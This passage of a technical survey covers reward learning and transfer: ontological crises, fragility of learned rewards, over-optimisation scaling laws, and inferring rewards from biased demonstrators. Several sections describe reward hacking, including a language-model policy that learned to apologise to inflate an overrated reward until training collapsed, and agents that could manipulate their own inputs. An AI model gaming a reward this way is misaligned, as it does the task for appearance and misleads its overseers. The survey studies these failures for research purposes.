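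Another problem is that GIFT can only give a new object the score of a familiar one. If acid spills in the warehouse, the robot can treat it as a puddle, with a penalty of 4 points, or as irrelevant, with no penalty. The right penalty could be far larger. Amin, Dennler and Bobu prove a limit on the error from this kind of matching, but they assume that objects the language model classifies as similar have similar rewards, which is false for the acid. An alternative is to treat the acid's score as unknown and plan cautiously, as inverse reward design does.

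### Concepts that come apart

People can easily say that acid is worse than water, but in other cases the new environment raises a question they have never had to answer. An agent's goal refers to things in its model of the world, and a better model may not contain those things or may divide them up differently. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this problem an *ontological crisis*. In one example, an agent must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its model describes as the movement of atoms. If its designers give it a quantum model instead, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and it is not obvious how the old goal applies.

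In a smaller, more precise example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four places, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. "The right end" and "the fourth place from the left" meant the same place in its old model but mean different places in the new one, so the agent needs some way to choose between them.

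De Blanc proposes a translation between the two models that preserves their predictions. The agent can take a place in the new corridor, find its equivalent in the old one, predict the effect of a move there, and translate the answer back. A good translation gives nearly the same result as predicting the move directly in the new corridor. It must also work in the opposite direction and preserve what the agent would see. A computer search found a translation that matches the two left ends, matches the two right ends, and maps the new middle place about equally to the old second and third places. The agent should therefore stand at the right end, which matches most people's intuition.

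The translation depends on how the corridor works and what the agent can see, not on why the programmer chose the goal. If the programmer chose the old right end because it was three steps from a door on the left, the agent should stand in the fourth place in the new corridor, but the translation would still send it to the fifth. Similarly, if the goal was the old second place, the translation would give the agent half credit for standing in the new middle place, whether or not that was useful to the programmer. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

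Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, later introduced the broader term *model splintering* for cases where features that always went together in one model separate in another, so that a concept or reward based on them becomes unclear. For example, a person's heart, breathing and brain used to stop within minutes of each other, so "keep the patient alive" could have referred to any of them. Ventilators then allowed the heart to keep beating after the brain had permanently stopped working. A reward learned from older hospital records would not show whether such a patient counted as alive, because the records included none. Doctors and legislators had to decide, and some people still reject the definition of brain death that most countries adopted.

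Designers could try to avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people care about the world outside the agent, and an agent rewarded for its inputs may manipulate them. In Armstrong's approach, the agent notices that a concept has splintered, works out several ways to extend it, and then acts cautiously or asks people which they prefer.

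The main objection to choosing an extension automatically is that all extensions that agree with the old concept in the old cases fit the old data equally well, so those data cannot show which one people would endorse. Asking people provides new evidence, but they may disagree, and their answers may depend on how the options are described. De Blanc suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when their understanding of the world changes. This could give designers a better prior for choosing an extension, although people might still reject the result in a case nobody had considered.

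## Training a new policy on a learned reward

A learned reward can fail even if the environment stays the same. Suppose a neural network learns to score squares on the warehouse floor from people's comparisons of sensible routes, and mistakenly gives 15 points for reaching a corner behind some shelving. None of the compared routes goes near that corner, so the mistake doesn't affect how well the network predicts people's choices. But a robot that trains on these scores tries routes until it finds the highest-scoring one, and it ends up going to the corner because 15 points is more than it can get at the dock. A more thorough search for high scores finds more good behaviour, but also more behaviour that the network has overrated.

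Using a learned reward in a new environment nearly always means training a new policy on it. Researchers test this step separately through *relearning*, in which they freeze the reward and train a new policy from scratch in the original environment. If the new policy does badly there, new dynamics and unfamiliar objects can't be the cause.

### Freezing the reward and starting again

In methods like Christiano and colleagues', people compare clips of the current policy's behaviour, so the policy and the reward develop together. Researchers usually judge the learned reward by how well the policy trained alongside it performs. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) instead trained new policies on the finished reward. They used a known reward to simulate the human comparisons.

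The main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated running task. Every run collected 2,000 comparisons, but the first policy trained for 1 million steps in some runs and 8 million in others. Each training length had ten learned rewards, with five new policies trained on each. Longer training improved the first policy but made the frozen reward worse, and new policies scored lower when their reward came from the 8-million-step runs, even though the robot, task and training algorithm were the same.

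McKinney and colleagues offer the plausible hypothesis that the clips were the cause. With 8 million steps of practice, the first policy ran well for much of the process, so most comparisons were between two examples of good running. A new policy starts by flailing, so it needs a reward that scores slightly better flailing above bad flailing. The runs with less practice produced clips of every quality, which covered that stage too. Szot and colleagues' X-shaped reward similarly gave little guidance away from the demonstrated paths.

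A second test shows a different kind of failure. A wall with a narrow gap divides a 20-by-20 grid into an inside room and an outside room, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inside room. The first policy soon learned to stay there, so the comparisons contained little information about the outside room, and a single network's scores for the squares there were close to arbitrary. Some new policies did much better than the first one, but nearly as many earned almost no reward because they went to an outside square that the network had overrated.

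McKinney and colleagues removed these failures with an *ensemble* of five networks, each trained on a different resampling of the comparisons, using the average score as the reward. Every new policy then did at least as well as the first. Averaging works because the networks tend to overrate different squares. If one network gives 14 points to a square worth −1 and the other four score it correctly, the average is 2, so a policy would still earn more from the inside room if that room offers 10. The ensemble had almost no effect on the first policy, so evaluating only that policy, as is usual, would have missed the benefit.

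Averaging can't remove a mistake that all five networks share. Michaud and colleagues' network gave a point whenever no goal block was visible, and five copies of it might all have learned the same shortcut. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites 2023 research in which ensembles reduced this kind of failure in language models but did not eliminate it.

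McKinney and colleagues caution that both tasks have simple rewards and that the remedies that worked may not work at a larger scale. On a smaller, 10-by-10 grid, extra practice did not harm new policies, even though the learned reward drifted further from the true one. They suggest that on such a small grid, the first policy either finds the best behaviour or explores so little that reward learning fails altogether, which rules out a gradual decline.

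They also argue that if a method's reward can't train a new policy, the method has in effect learned a policy and used the reward only to train it. An engineer who needs only that policy in that environment can discard the reward, but the reward is the part that matters for transfer.

### Why a small average error is not enough

Designers usually test a reward model on held-out examples of the same kind as its training data, but a good result on this test can be misleading. Suppose a question has 10,000 possible answers, all equally common in the data. One answer has a true reward of 0.9 and the rest have a true reward of 0. The reward model scores every answer correctly except one, which it scores 1 instead of 0. Its root-mean-square error is only 0.01, but a policy that maximises the learned reward always gives that answer, so its regret is 0.9, the largest possible.

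Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a bound that includes the missing factor. For any policy,

|average learned reward − average true reward| ≤ C × (root-mean-square error on the training data)

where C measures how far the policy's behaviour has moved from the data. To calculate it, let w be the number of times more common an answer is under the policy than in the data. Then C is the square root of the average of w² over the data. The policy that always gives the overrated answer has a w of 10,000 for that answer and zero for the others, so C is 100. The bound is then 100 × 0.01 = 1, which is exactly the gap between the learned reward of 1 and the true reward of 0.

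As in Metelli and colleagues' analysis, regret depends on the errors for two policies, the one that training produces and the best one. It is therefore at most the training error multiplied by the sum of the two policies' values of C. A low training error guarantees low regret only if the data cover what both policies do. If either policy does something that never occurs in the data, there is no bound.

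A designer could guarantee a small C by restricting the policy. If no answer may become more than four times as common as in the data, C is at most 2, and the regret compared with the best policy under the same restriction is at most 0.04. But the policy can then give the 0.9-point answer at most four times in 10,000, so the restriction prevents most of the improvement along with the harm.

Tang and colleagues also show that C is at most the product of two factors, one for new questions and one for new answers. If the factors are 3 and 5, the training error could grow up to 15 times. Moving to a new environment and using a more aggressive policy can therefore worsen each other's effects.

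In practice, developers rarely impose a fixed cap. They subtract a penalty for *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from that of a reference model. The best policy under such a penalty has a simple form, which Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, take as their starting point:

P(answer) ∝ P_ref(answer) × exp(score / β)

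Here P_ref is the reference model's probability, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Because the score is in the exponent, lowering β quickly magnifies an error. The table shows the formula's results for the 10,000 answers.

| β | Chance of the good answer | Chance of the overrated answer | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.0005 | 0.0002 |
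| 0.1 | 20% | 55% | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 0.05 | 12% | 88% | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 0.02 | 0.7% | 99.3% | 0.999 | 0.006 |

As the penalty weakens, the learned reward keeps rising, while the true reward rises and then falls. Optimisation at first favours both high-scoring answers over the 9,998 others, but later it mostly favours the overrated answer over the good one.

Higuchi and colleagues also studied how a network finds the right features. In their model, each answer is a long list of numbers, and its quality depends on a single weighted combination of them that the network must discover. Giving more weight to high-reward examples can make the combination easier to find, but weighting them too heavily at the start makes the network overfit to a few misleading ones. Once the network has found the combination, a designer can lower β to favour the best answers, until the magnified errors outweigh the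 gain. The usable range of β is narrower if the weights come from an imperfect reward model instead of the true labels. The proofs cover a small network that learns from noisy scores of random inputs, so they describe a mechanism but don't give a value of β for a language model.

### Over-optimisation in language models

Training changes a language model's answers, so the reward model has to score different answers even when the questions stay the same. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy learned to get high scores by apologising, and kept doing so until the training run collapsed.

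The classic measurements of this effect come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model as the "gold" standard and trained smaller ones on its choices. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and tracked the gold score. It rose and then fell. When they sampled n answers and kept the highest-scoring one, the gold score followed

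R = d(a − bd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = a/2b and is back where it started at twice that distance. They chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Under reinforcement learning, the score followed a similar curve, d(a − b log d).

Normally distributed random errors would not explain the fall. If such errors vary as much as the true reward does, an answer that scores 3 points above average is really about 1.5 points better than average, so the true reward still rises with the score. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must either follow a different distribution or involve something besides noise, such as a reward model that breaks down on unusual answers.

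Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Like early stopping, the KL penalty limited how far the policy moved from its starting point but didn't improve the gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding about the penalty may depend on their training settings.

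Their work left open how far a given amount of data lets a designer optimise. Aouad and colleagues answer this with a model in which the rewards of different answers are independent draws from a bell curve. The achievable gain then grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. Designers should therefore raise K only as fast as log M. Moving from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases the square root of log M by just 40%. The predicted dependence on M fitted their experiments closely, though for the smallest reward model a plain logarithm fitted about as well. They selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train policies, so the formula still needs testing on full reinforcement learning.

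A reward model that is more accurate on a fixed test set can train a worse policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge which of two stories is better. Judges that wrote out their reasoning were more accurate on human-written stories than judges that answered immediately. But story-writing policies trained with the immediate judges reached the higher peak score in seven of eight matched comparisons. Within one training run of a reasoning judge, an earlier version with 79.2% accuracy also trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

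One policy trained by a reasoning judge peaked at an Elo rating of 803 and fell to 501 by the end of training. The largest policy trained by such a judge peaked after about 130 steps, and a policy half its size peaked after about 320. Gao and colleagues found that larger policies did not over-optimise sooner, but they measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point, not the number of training steps. The findings may differ because larger policies move the same distance in fewer steps.

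The advantage of the immediate judges is less certain than the seven wins suggest. The ratings came from another learned model that also answered immediately, and the two kinds of judge were trained differently. When a different model compared the policies' best stories, it preferred those from the immediate judges in only 42 of 80 comparisons. In one setting, 94% of these stories began with the same line. The policies may therefore have exploited the rating model as well as the judges that trained them.

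### Harder and unfamiliar tasks

Tests on new material give a rough idea of how well reward models transfer before any policy is trained on them. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark made mostly of unpublished questions from real users. Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on it than on an older benchmark. Part of the drop comes from the format, because the model must pick the best of four answers instead of the better of two. A model that scores the right answer above any one wrong answer 90% of the time would score it above all three only 73% of the time if its errors were independent.

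The top model's scores varied by subject. It scored 98.4% at telling relevant answers from off-topic ones, but 66.3% at identifying which answer followed a precise instruction, such as to avoid the letter u. Malik and colleagues also found that the best-scoring reward model may be a poor choice for training, because performance could drop sharply if the reward model and the policy came from different model families.

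The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) covers experiments that change the answers or the difficulty of the problems. In one, replacing some words with random ones reduced a reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7%. Reward models trained on easier mathematics problems were also less accurate on competition problems. Still, training a policy with a reward learned from easy problems gave 34.0% accuracy on harder ones, compared with 31.4% for a model trained on worked solutions to the full set. A roughly correct reward can therefore improve a policy if training stops before the policy starts to exploit the reward's errors.

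Average accuracy can also hide the errors that matter most. *CriticHack* (2026) examines reward models that score robots from images. For one such model, evaluation hid errors on the subset of cases that optimisation amplified.

### Repairing a reward with new feedback

If the errors lie in behaviour that nobody has judged, a designer can let the policy find that behaviour and then have it judged. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to a model that proposes experiments, with a second model predicting how much each would help. The true average gain equals the predicted gain plus the prediction error on the current proposals, so the method runs some of the highest-rated proposals from time to time and adds their real results to the predictor's records. This corrects the predictor's errors on the kinds of proposals the search is moving towards. Repeatedly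 retraining the reward model slows over-optimisation, but each round brings a smaller improvement, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start from a hand-written reward and learn a correction to add to it. In each round, they train a policy on the current reward and compare its behaviour with a reference policy's. If the original reward already ranks a pair of behaviours correctly, training favours leaving its scores unchanged. If the ranking is wrong, training favours lowering the score of the worse behaviour over raising the score of the better one, since hand-written rewards often fail by overrating something.

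This preference can greatly reduce the feedback needed. Suppose the hand-written reward ranks a bad option first and the best option second. One comparison with the reference policy can lower the bad option's ranking, and the next policy will choose the best one. But the method can also stop too soon. If the new policy beats the reference policy without being the best available, the reward already ranks that pair correctly, so the comparison doesn't correct it.

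Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on simulations of pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and motorway traffic, and on a small grid where an agent waters tomatoes. They used simulated preferences instead of human ones. With the amount of feedback they allowed, the method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch. It worked about as well with a random reference policy, but failed on the grid when the starting reward was a random network. It therefore needs a hand-written reward that is at least partly right.

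They also ran the relearning test that McKinney and colleagues had called for. New policies trained from scratch on the repaired rewards came close to the best achievable performance in the pandemic, insulin and traffic simulations. Training these policies for longer than during the repair either helped or made no difference in the pandemic and traffic simulations. In the insulin simulation, where the original reward had weighted the cost of treatment above the patient's health, much longer training eventually made the policy worse.

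Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair. This advice is reasonable in the original environment but harder to follow in a new one, where a policy may need more training to reach the same skill. Without the true reward, nobody can see when the policy's performance starts to fall.

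## Mistaking the demonstrator's limits for preferences

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires a model of how the demonstrator turns goals into actions. The methods described so far assume either perfect planning or planning with random mistakes. Real people also misjudge risks, forget things and plan only a limited number of steps ahead. A model that leaves out such a limit is called *misspecified*. The learner can usually still fit the behaviour by changing the reward, but it then treats a mistake as a preference. The error carries over to the target environment with the reward, and an agent without the person's limits will pursue the false preference there.

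### A person who looks two steps ahead

Suppose a maze contains a large prize worth 10 points and a small one worth 6. Reaching either prize ends the task, each step subtracts 0.5 points, staying put earns nothing, and there is no discounting. The person sees only what lies within two steps and picks the best option in that range. The learner is given the prize values and has to infer the step penalty, c, assuming that the person takes the whole maze into account.

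In the small maze, both prizes are two steps away, and the person takes the large one. The learner infers that 10 − 2c is above zero. In the large maze, the small prize is two steps away and the large one is six. The large prize is still the better choice, by 7 points to 5, but the person doesn't see it and takes the small one. A full planner would take the small prize only if 6 − 2c were greater than both 10 − 6c and zero.

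| | Small maze | Large maze |
|---|---|---|
| Best choice | Large prize | Large prize |
| What the person takes | Large prize | Small prize |
| Step costs that fit, assuming full planning | Below 5 | Between 1 and 3 |
| Is the true cost of 0.5 among them? | Yes | No |

Suppose the learner settles on a penalty of 2 per step, and a capable agent uses this reward in a third maze, where the only prize is the large one, six steps away. The agent can see the prize and plan the route, but it values the trip at 10 − 12 = −2 and stays put, missing the 7 points the trip is worth under the person's true reward. The person would have stayed put too, because they wouldn't have seen the prize. The learner mistook their short-sightedness for a dislike of walking. If the learner had used only the small maze and guessed any penalty below 1, the agent would have taken the large prize in all three mazes and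 outperformed the person.

The second environment ruled out the true reward, which could not have happened if the learner had a correct model of the demonstrator. Allowing for random mistakes would not have helped much. A noisy full planner whose steps cost 0.5 would take the small prize in the large maze about 12% of the time, so the chance of its doing so ten times in a row is less than one in a billion. The learner would instead attribute these choices to a higher step cost. If it knew about the two-step limit, it would correctly infer only that c is below 3.

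In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) describe a similar case in a small gridworld, where a short-sighted person goes to a nearby reward because the better one is out of range. They simulated many biases and found that a learner that treats a biased person as merely noisy can do worse than one that ignores the behaviour and keeps its initial beliefs.

They also found that a bias can make the reward easier to infer if the learner models it correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, which revealed almost nothing about the reward. A driver who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to them, and this behaviour provided about half of the information needed to identify the reward. In many cases, a learner given the type of bias but not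 its strength still did better than one that assumed random noise.

### Why behaviour cannot separate goals from biases

A learner might try to infer the bias and the reward together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can never separate them. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a *planner*, any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases. The learner sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and many different pairs produce the same one. The person in the maze, for example, might:

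- want the prizes, slightly dislike walking and look two steps ahead;
- want nothing and make these moves regardless;
- value each move they make for its own sake and think only about the present move;
- hate the prizes, enjoy walking and always pick the option within two steps that is worst by their own standards.

All four explanations fit the observed behaviour perfectly, however many mazes the learner watches. Any reward function fits if it is paired with a planner that ignores it and outputs that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, whatever the agent then does, its regret under some compatible reward is at least half the largest possible regret.

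Among theories that fit equally well, people usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Any program that generates the person's behaviour needs only a short addition to become the second or third explanation. The fourth is about as simple as the first, since it only reverses the first's reward and planner. The sensible explanation, they argue, needs much more information, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. For example, in one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

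The first half of this argument is a proof, for any programming language in which the additions are short. The second half, that the sensible explanation is much longer, is a conjecture. The conjecture matters because a simplicity prior halves a theory's probability for each extra bit of length. If the sensible explanation were the shortest, a rival that needed 20 more bits would start out about a million times less likely than it. Armstrong and Mindermann support the conjecture by pointing out that people disagree about what is rational, across cultures and even with their own earlier judgements, and that nobody has found a simple theory that separates goals from biases.

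### Assumptions that can separate them

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people want or when they act sensibly. The learner cannot get these assumptions from observation alone. People must share some of them, since they often agree that someone else is making a mistake.

A learner could assume that people act well in easy situations. Suppose the person in the maze will also walk two steps for a prize worth 1.5 points. If the person plans fully, this choice implies that c is below 0.75, but their behavior in the large maze implies that c is above 1. The contradiction shows that some part of the model is wrong, but doesn't identify which part. A learner that trusts the easy choice can keep c below 0.75 and conclude that the person planned badly in the large maze.

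The learner could also use a second kind of feedback, by showing the person two finished routes through the large maze. The person can then compare 7 points with 5 without having to plan. But answers are behaviour too, so the same argument applies to them, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change what people say about their own values. The learner still has to assume that people judge routes better than they plan them, which is plausible and close to what Leike and colleagues assume in their case for reward modelling.

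A learner could also estimate the bias from many tasks. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, taking a map and a reward and producing a policy. The data were 8,000 policies from simulated demonstrators in random gridworlds. In one version, the learner was given the rewards for 7,000 of these tasks, learned the planner from them and then inferred the other 1,000 rewards. In the other, it was given none of the rewards. The network first learned to imitate a perfect planner, and the learner then adjusted the planner and the estimated rewards together.

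The table shows how much of the maximum reward an agent earned by planning perfectly with the inferred reward.

| Demonstrator | Assumed perfect | Assumed noisy | Planner learned, some rewards known | Planner learned, near-perfect start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% |
| Perfect | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 88.5% |
| Short-sighted | 82.8% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 82.6% |
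| Short-sighted and noisy | 77.7% | 90.8% | 95.6% | 91.9% |

Learning the planner helped on average, but not with the short-sighted demonstrator who made no random mistakes. The network also planned imperfectly. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planning calculation, the score for the perfect demonstrator rose to 98.1%. They conclude that the accuracy lost by planning with a network outweighs the benefit of learning the bias. Their figures support this only for demonstrators who made no random mistakes. The exact calculation scored below 10% with two of the demonstrators who did make them, and its overall average of 71.9% was well below the averages for both learned planners.

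One version adjusted the planner and rewards together without the near-perfect start. Acting on the rewards it learned earned only 2.6% of the maximum. Yet in new gridworlds with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72.4% of the perfect demonstrator's actions, compared with 63.6% for the version with the near-perfect start. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that a planner and reward can together predict behaviour well even if the reward is wrong.

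### Which errors are harmless

No model of a person will be exactly right, so a designer needs to know which errors matter. Skalse and Abate give a precise definition. Let g(R) be the behaviour that a person with reward R actually shows, and f(R) the behaviour that the learner expects. If the true reward is R*, the learner sees g(R*) and returns some reward R_H that would explain it:

f(R_H) = g(R*)

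The model f is *robust to misspecification* with g if every such R_H is equivalent to R*, whatever R* is. Two rewards are equivalent if they have the same best policies or, in a stricter sense, if they rank all policies the same way. The definition also requires that f differs from g, that f can produce every behaviour g can, and that the learner would succeed if f were correct.

A learner that assumes perfect planning is not robust to any error in that assumption. The standard noisy model still finds the best policies as long as the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often, whatever the pattern of their mistakes. To rank all policies correctly, the model can be wrong only about how noisy the person is, because that error just multiplies the reward by a positive number. With a little noise added, the person in the maze meets the condition for finding the best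 policy in the small maze. They don't meet it in the large one, because their most common first move there is towards the wrong prize.

Errors about the environment are more dangerous. None of the standard models is robust if the learner is wrong about the dynamics the demonstrator planned with or the demonstrator's discount factor. Skalse and Abate find the discount factor result surprising, since researchers often choose that factor somewhat arbitrarily. Their longer analysis shows that the error in the reward can be large even when either of these errors is small. Like their results on transfer, these results describe the worst case.

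The longer analysis also shows that, under any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, a tiny error in predicted behaviour can lead to a completely wrong reward. The proof relies on rewards so close to zero that the person hardly cares what happens, and Skalse and Abate suggest excluding such rewards.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also construct a case in which a small error in the model ruins the reward, but it requires a person whose bias falls on exactly the actions in the dataset. For better-behaved models, they prove that

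expected squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/k) × average KL divergence

where the KL divergence is between the person's real and assumed behaviour, and k measures how sharply the behaviour depends on the reward. Roughly, the condition is that making an option more rewarding never makes a person who already prefers it switch to another. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates this condition, but it held for many of the natural biases they tried.

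Their result shows that improving the model is worthwhile, but it doesn't guarantee transfer. It assumes that the data would identify the reward if the model were correct, and it bounds the error in the reward's parameters, not the regret in a new environment. Villin and colleagues report that their guarantees for learning from several environments still hold for an imperfect demonstrator, but with an added error proportional to how far the demonstrator falls short of the best policy.

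### Evidence from real people

Hong and colleagues also tested their idea on ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from how they flew. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed skilled flying would misjudge where they were heading. As the researchers made the learner's model of the players more accurate, the error in the inferred position fell, and they saw no sign that a small error in the model caused a large error in the position.

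*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) models limited foresight by extending adversarial IRL with several policies that share one reward but add it up over different numbers of steps. Another network sets each policy's weight in each state, because people may look less far ahead when a car is close. On data from 52 people crossing a simulated road, the method predicted 64.7% of actions, compared with 54.9% for standard adversarial IRL. On a highway driving task with 47 people, it predicted 71.8%, compared with 62.9%.

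The learned rewards changed less than these gains might suggest. Their correlation with the standard method's rewards was about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for driving, close to the correlation between repeated runs of the same method. The better model of planning may therefore have improved the predictions mainly by changing the policy. A copied policy with no reward predicted actions better than either method on both tasks.

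Other researchers model different limits. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) treats what people pay attention to as a source of bias that a learner can estimate from their behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the assumption that a person's policy stays fixed, since someone new to a task may improve. A learner that treats early and later attempts alike could mistake a beginner's errors for preferences.

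## What one-shot and meta reinforcement learning offer reward inference

Shah and colleagues' learner used thousands of earlier tasks to learn how its demonstrators planned. Meta reinforcement learning goes further by letting earlier tasks shape nearly the whole learning process. Researchers developed it for agents that receive a reward and have to find a good policy, so it has to be adapted somewhat to help a learner that must infer the reward.

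### Two loops of learning

Suppose a company has many warehouses with the same floor plan, but the loading dock is in a different place in each, and the robot isn't told where. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent would have to learn each warehouse from scratch. A meta-trained agent practises on many warehouses first, and can then find and use the dock in a new one within a few trips.

The training has two loops. The *inner loop* takes the states, actions and rewards that the agent has collected in one task and turns them into a policy for that task. The *outer loop* draws tasks from a *task distribution*, runs the inner loop on each and adjusts it so that the resulting policies earn more. If D is the data from one task and f is an inner loop with adjustable numbers θ, the outer loop looks for the θ that maximises

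J(θ) = average, over tasks, of the return earned by the policy f(D; θ)

The designer can leave the first few episodes out of this score. A robot can then use them to drive past every place the dock might be, while a robot scored from the first episode has to search and deliver at the same time.

*A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that has to find a hidden goal on a circle. After meta-training, the agent needs a handful of episodes, whereas a standard algorithm may need hundreds of thousands of interactions. But this requires a great deal of training beforehand, and the inner loop may work badly on tasks unlike those used in training.

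### Three designs for the inner loop

*RL²* (2016) uses a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from each step to the next. At every step the network receives the current state, the last action and the last reward. The outer loop changes the network's weights slowly, over many tasks. Within one task the weights stay fixed and only the memory changes, which carries over from one episode to the next. Nobody has to program a search strategy. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the outer loop maximises total reward over several episodes, which favours exploring early so that the later episodes go well.

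Model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, keeps an ordinary learning rule and optimises its starting point. The agent collects data with an initial policy φ₀ and takes a step in the direction that most increases its return:

φ₁ = φ₀ + α∇J(φ₀)

Here α is the step size and ∇J is the gradient of the return. The outer loop adjusts φ₀ to improve the results of φ₁. For example, suppose a policy is a single number, the position in an aisle where the robot stops, and the return is minus the squared distance from the right position. With α at 0.25, one step moves the policy halfway to the right position. If that position is 2 in half of the tasks and 6 in the rest, a policy that starts at 0 ends up at 1 or 3, with an average return of −5. A policy that starts at 4 ends up at 3 or 5, with an average return of −1.

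The third design treats the task as a hidden variable and infers it. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) trains a network that reads the agent's experience and returns a probability distribution over a short list of numbers describing the task. A second network, the decoder, learns to use those numbers to predict states and rewards, including ones the agent hasn't reached yet. The policy receives the whole distribution, so it can act differently when the task is still uncertain. If the dock is equally likely to be on any of 20 squares and the robot has visited five without finding it, each of the others has a probability of 1/15, and a sensible route passes through as many of them as possible. An earlier method, PEARL, instead draws one guess from the distribution, acts for an episode as if it were correct, and then updates the distribution.

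The methods differ in how quickly they learn to reach a hidden goal in a grid of 25 squares. An ideal searcher gets the best possible score from the second episode on, and VariBAD from the third. An agent that draws one guess at a time about the goal's location needs about six episodes, because it keeps crossing squares it has already ruled out. On simulated robots, only VariBAD and RL² adapted within a single episode, while PEARL started to do well in the third.

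MAML adapts more slowly than a recurrent agent but copes better with tasks unlike those it trained on. In a kitchen example from Beck and colleagues, an agent that learns by gradient steps may touch a hot stove several times before it learns not to, while a recurrent agent may need to touch it only once. But a recurrent agent that never encountered a stove in training is unlikely to learn to use one, whereas an agent that learns by gradient steps still could with enough data.

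### One demonstration in, one policy out

One-shot imitation uses the same two loops, with a demonstration in place of the agent's own trials. In *One-Shot Imitation Learning*, Duan, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a network on pairs of demonstrations of the same task. The network received the whole first demonstration and one situation from the second, and was trained to output the demonstrator's action in that situation. The two demonstrations started from different arrangements, so copying the first one's movements would not have worked.

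Each task was to stack blocks into a given layout of towers with a simulated robot arm. Duan and colleagues trained on 140 layouts, each demonstrated 1,000 times by a scripted program, and tested on 43 others. The table gives success rates on the test layouts after one demonstration.

| Stacking operations needed | Scripted demonstrator | One-shot policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.8% | 94.9% |
| 4 | 77.6% | 77.0% |
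| 6 | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| 8 | 29.0% | 18.0% |

The network mostly inferred the correct layout. Of the attempts with eight operations, 62.4% ended in an accident such as a block falling off the table, and only 2.4% ended in a wrong layout. Some accidents may have hidden later layout mistakes, but the script that provided the demonstrations was also clumsy on long tasks.

A simpler experiment shows that a network can easily learn to rely on irrelevant details of a demonstration. A point had to move to one of ten landmarks, and the demonstration showed which one. A plain recurrent network succeeded 91.9% of the time with demonstrations and starting positions from its training data, but only 50.5% of the time with new ones. A network that used only where the demonstration ended, and matched this to a landmark, always succeeded.

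Language models now do something similar when a user puts a few worked examples in the prompt. Beck and colleagues describe this *in-context learning* as a form of meta-imitation in which each prompt is a new task.

### Replacing the policy with a reward

A one-shot imitator returns a policy, and like any copied policy, it can fail when the same actions have different effects. Duan and colleagues varied the layouts and starting positions, but the arm always worked the same way, so the network would not have learned which movements to make with a different arm. If a learner instead returned a reward such as "this block on top of that one", a planner or a new round of reinforcement learning would work out the movements.

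| | Meta reinforcement learning | One-shot imitation | Meta-learned reward inference |
|---|---|---|---|
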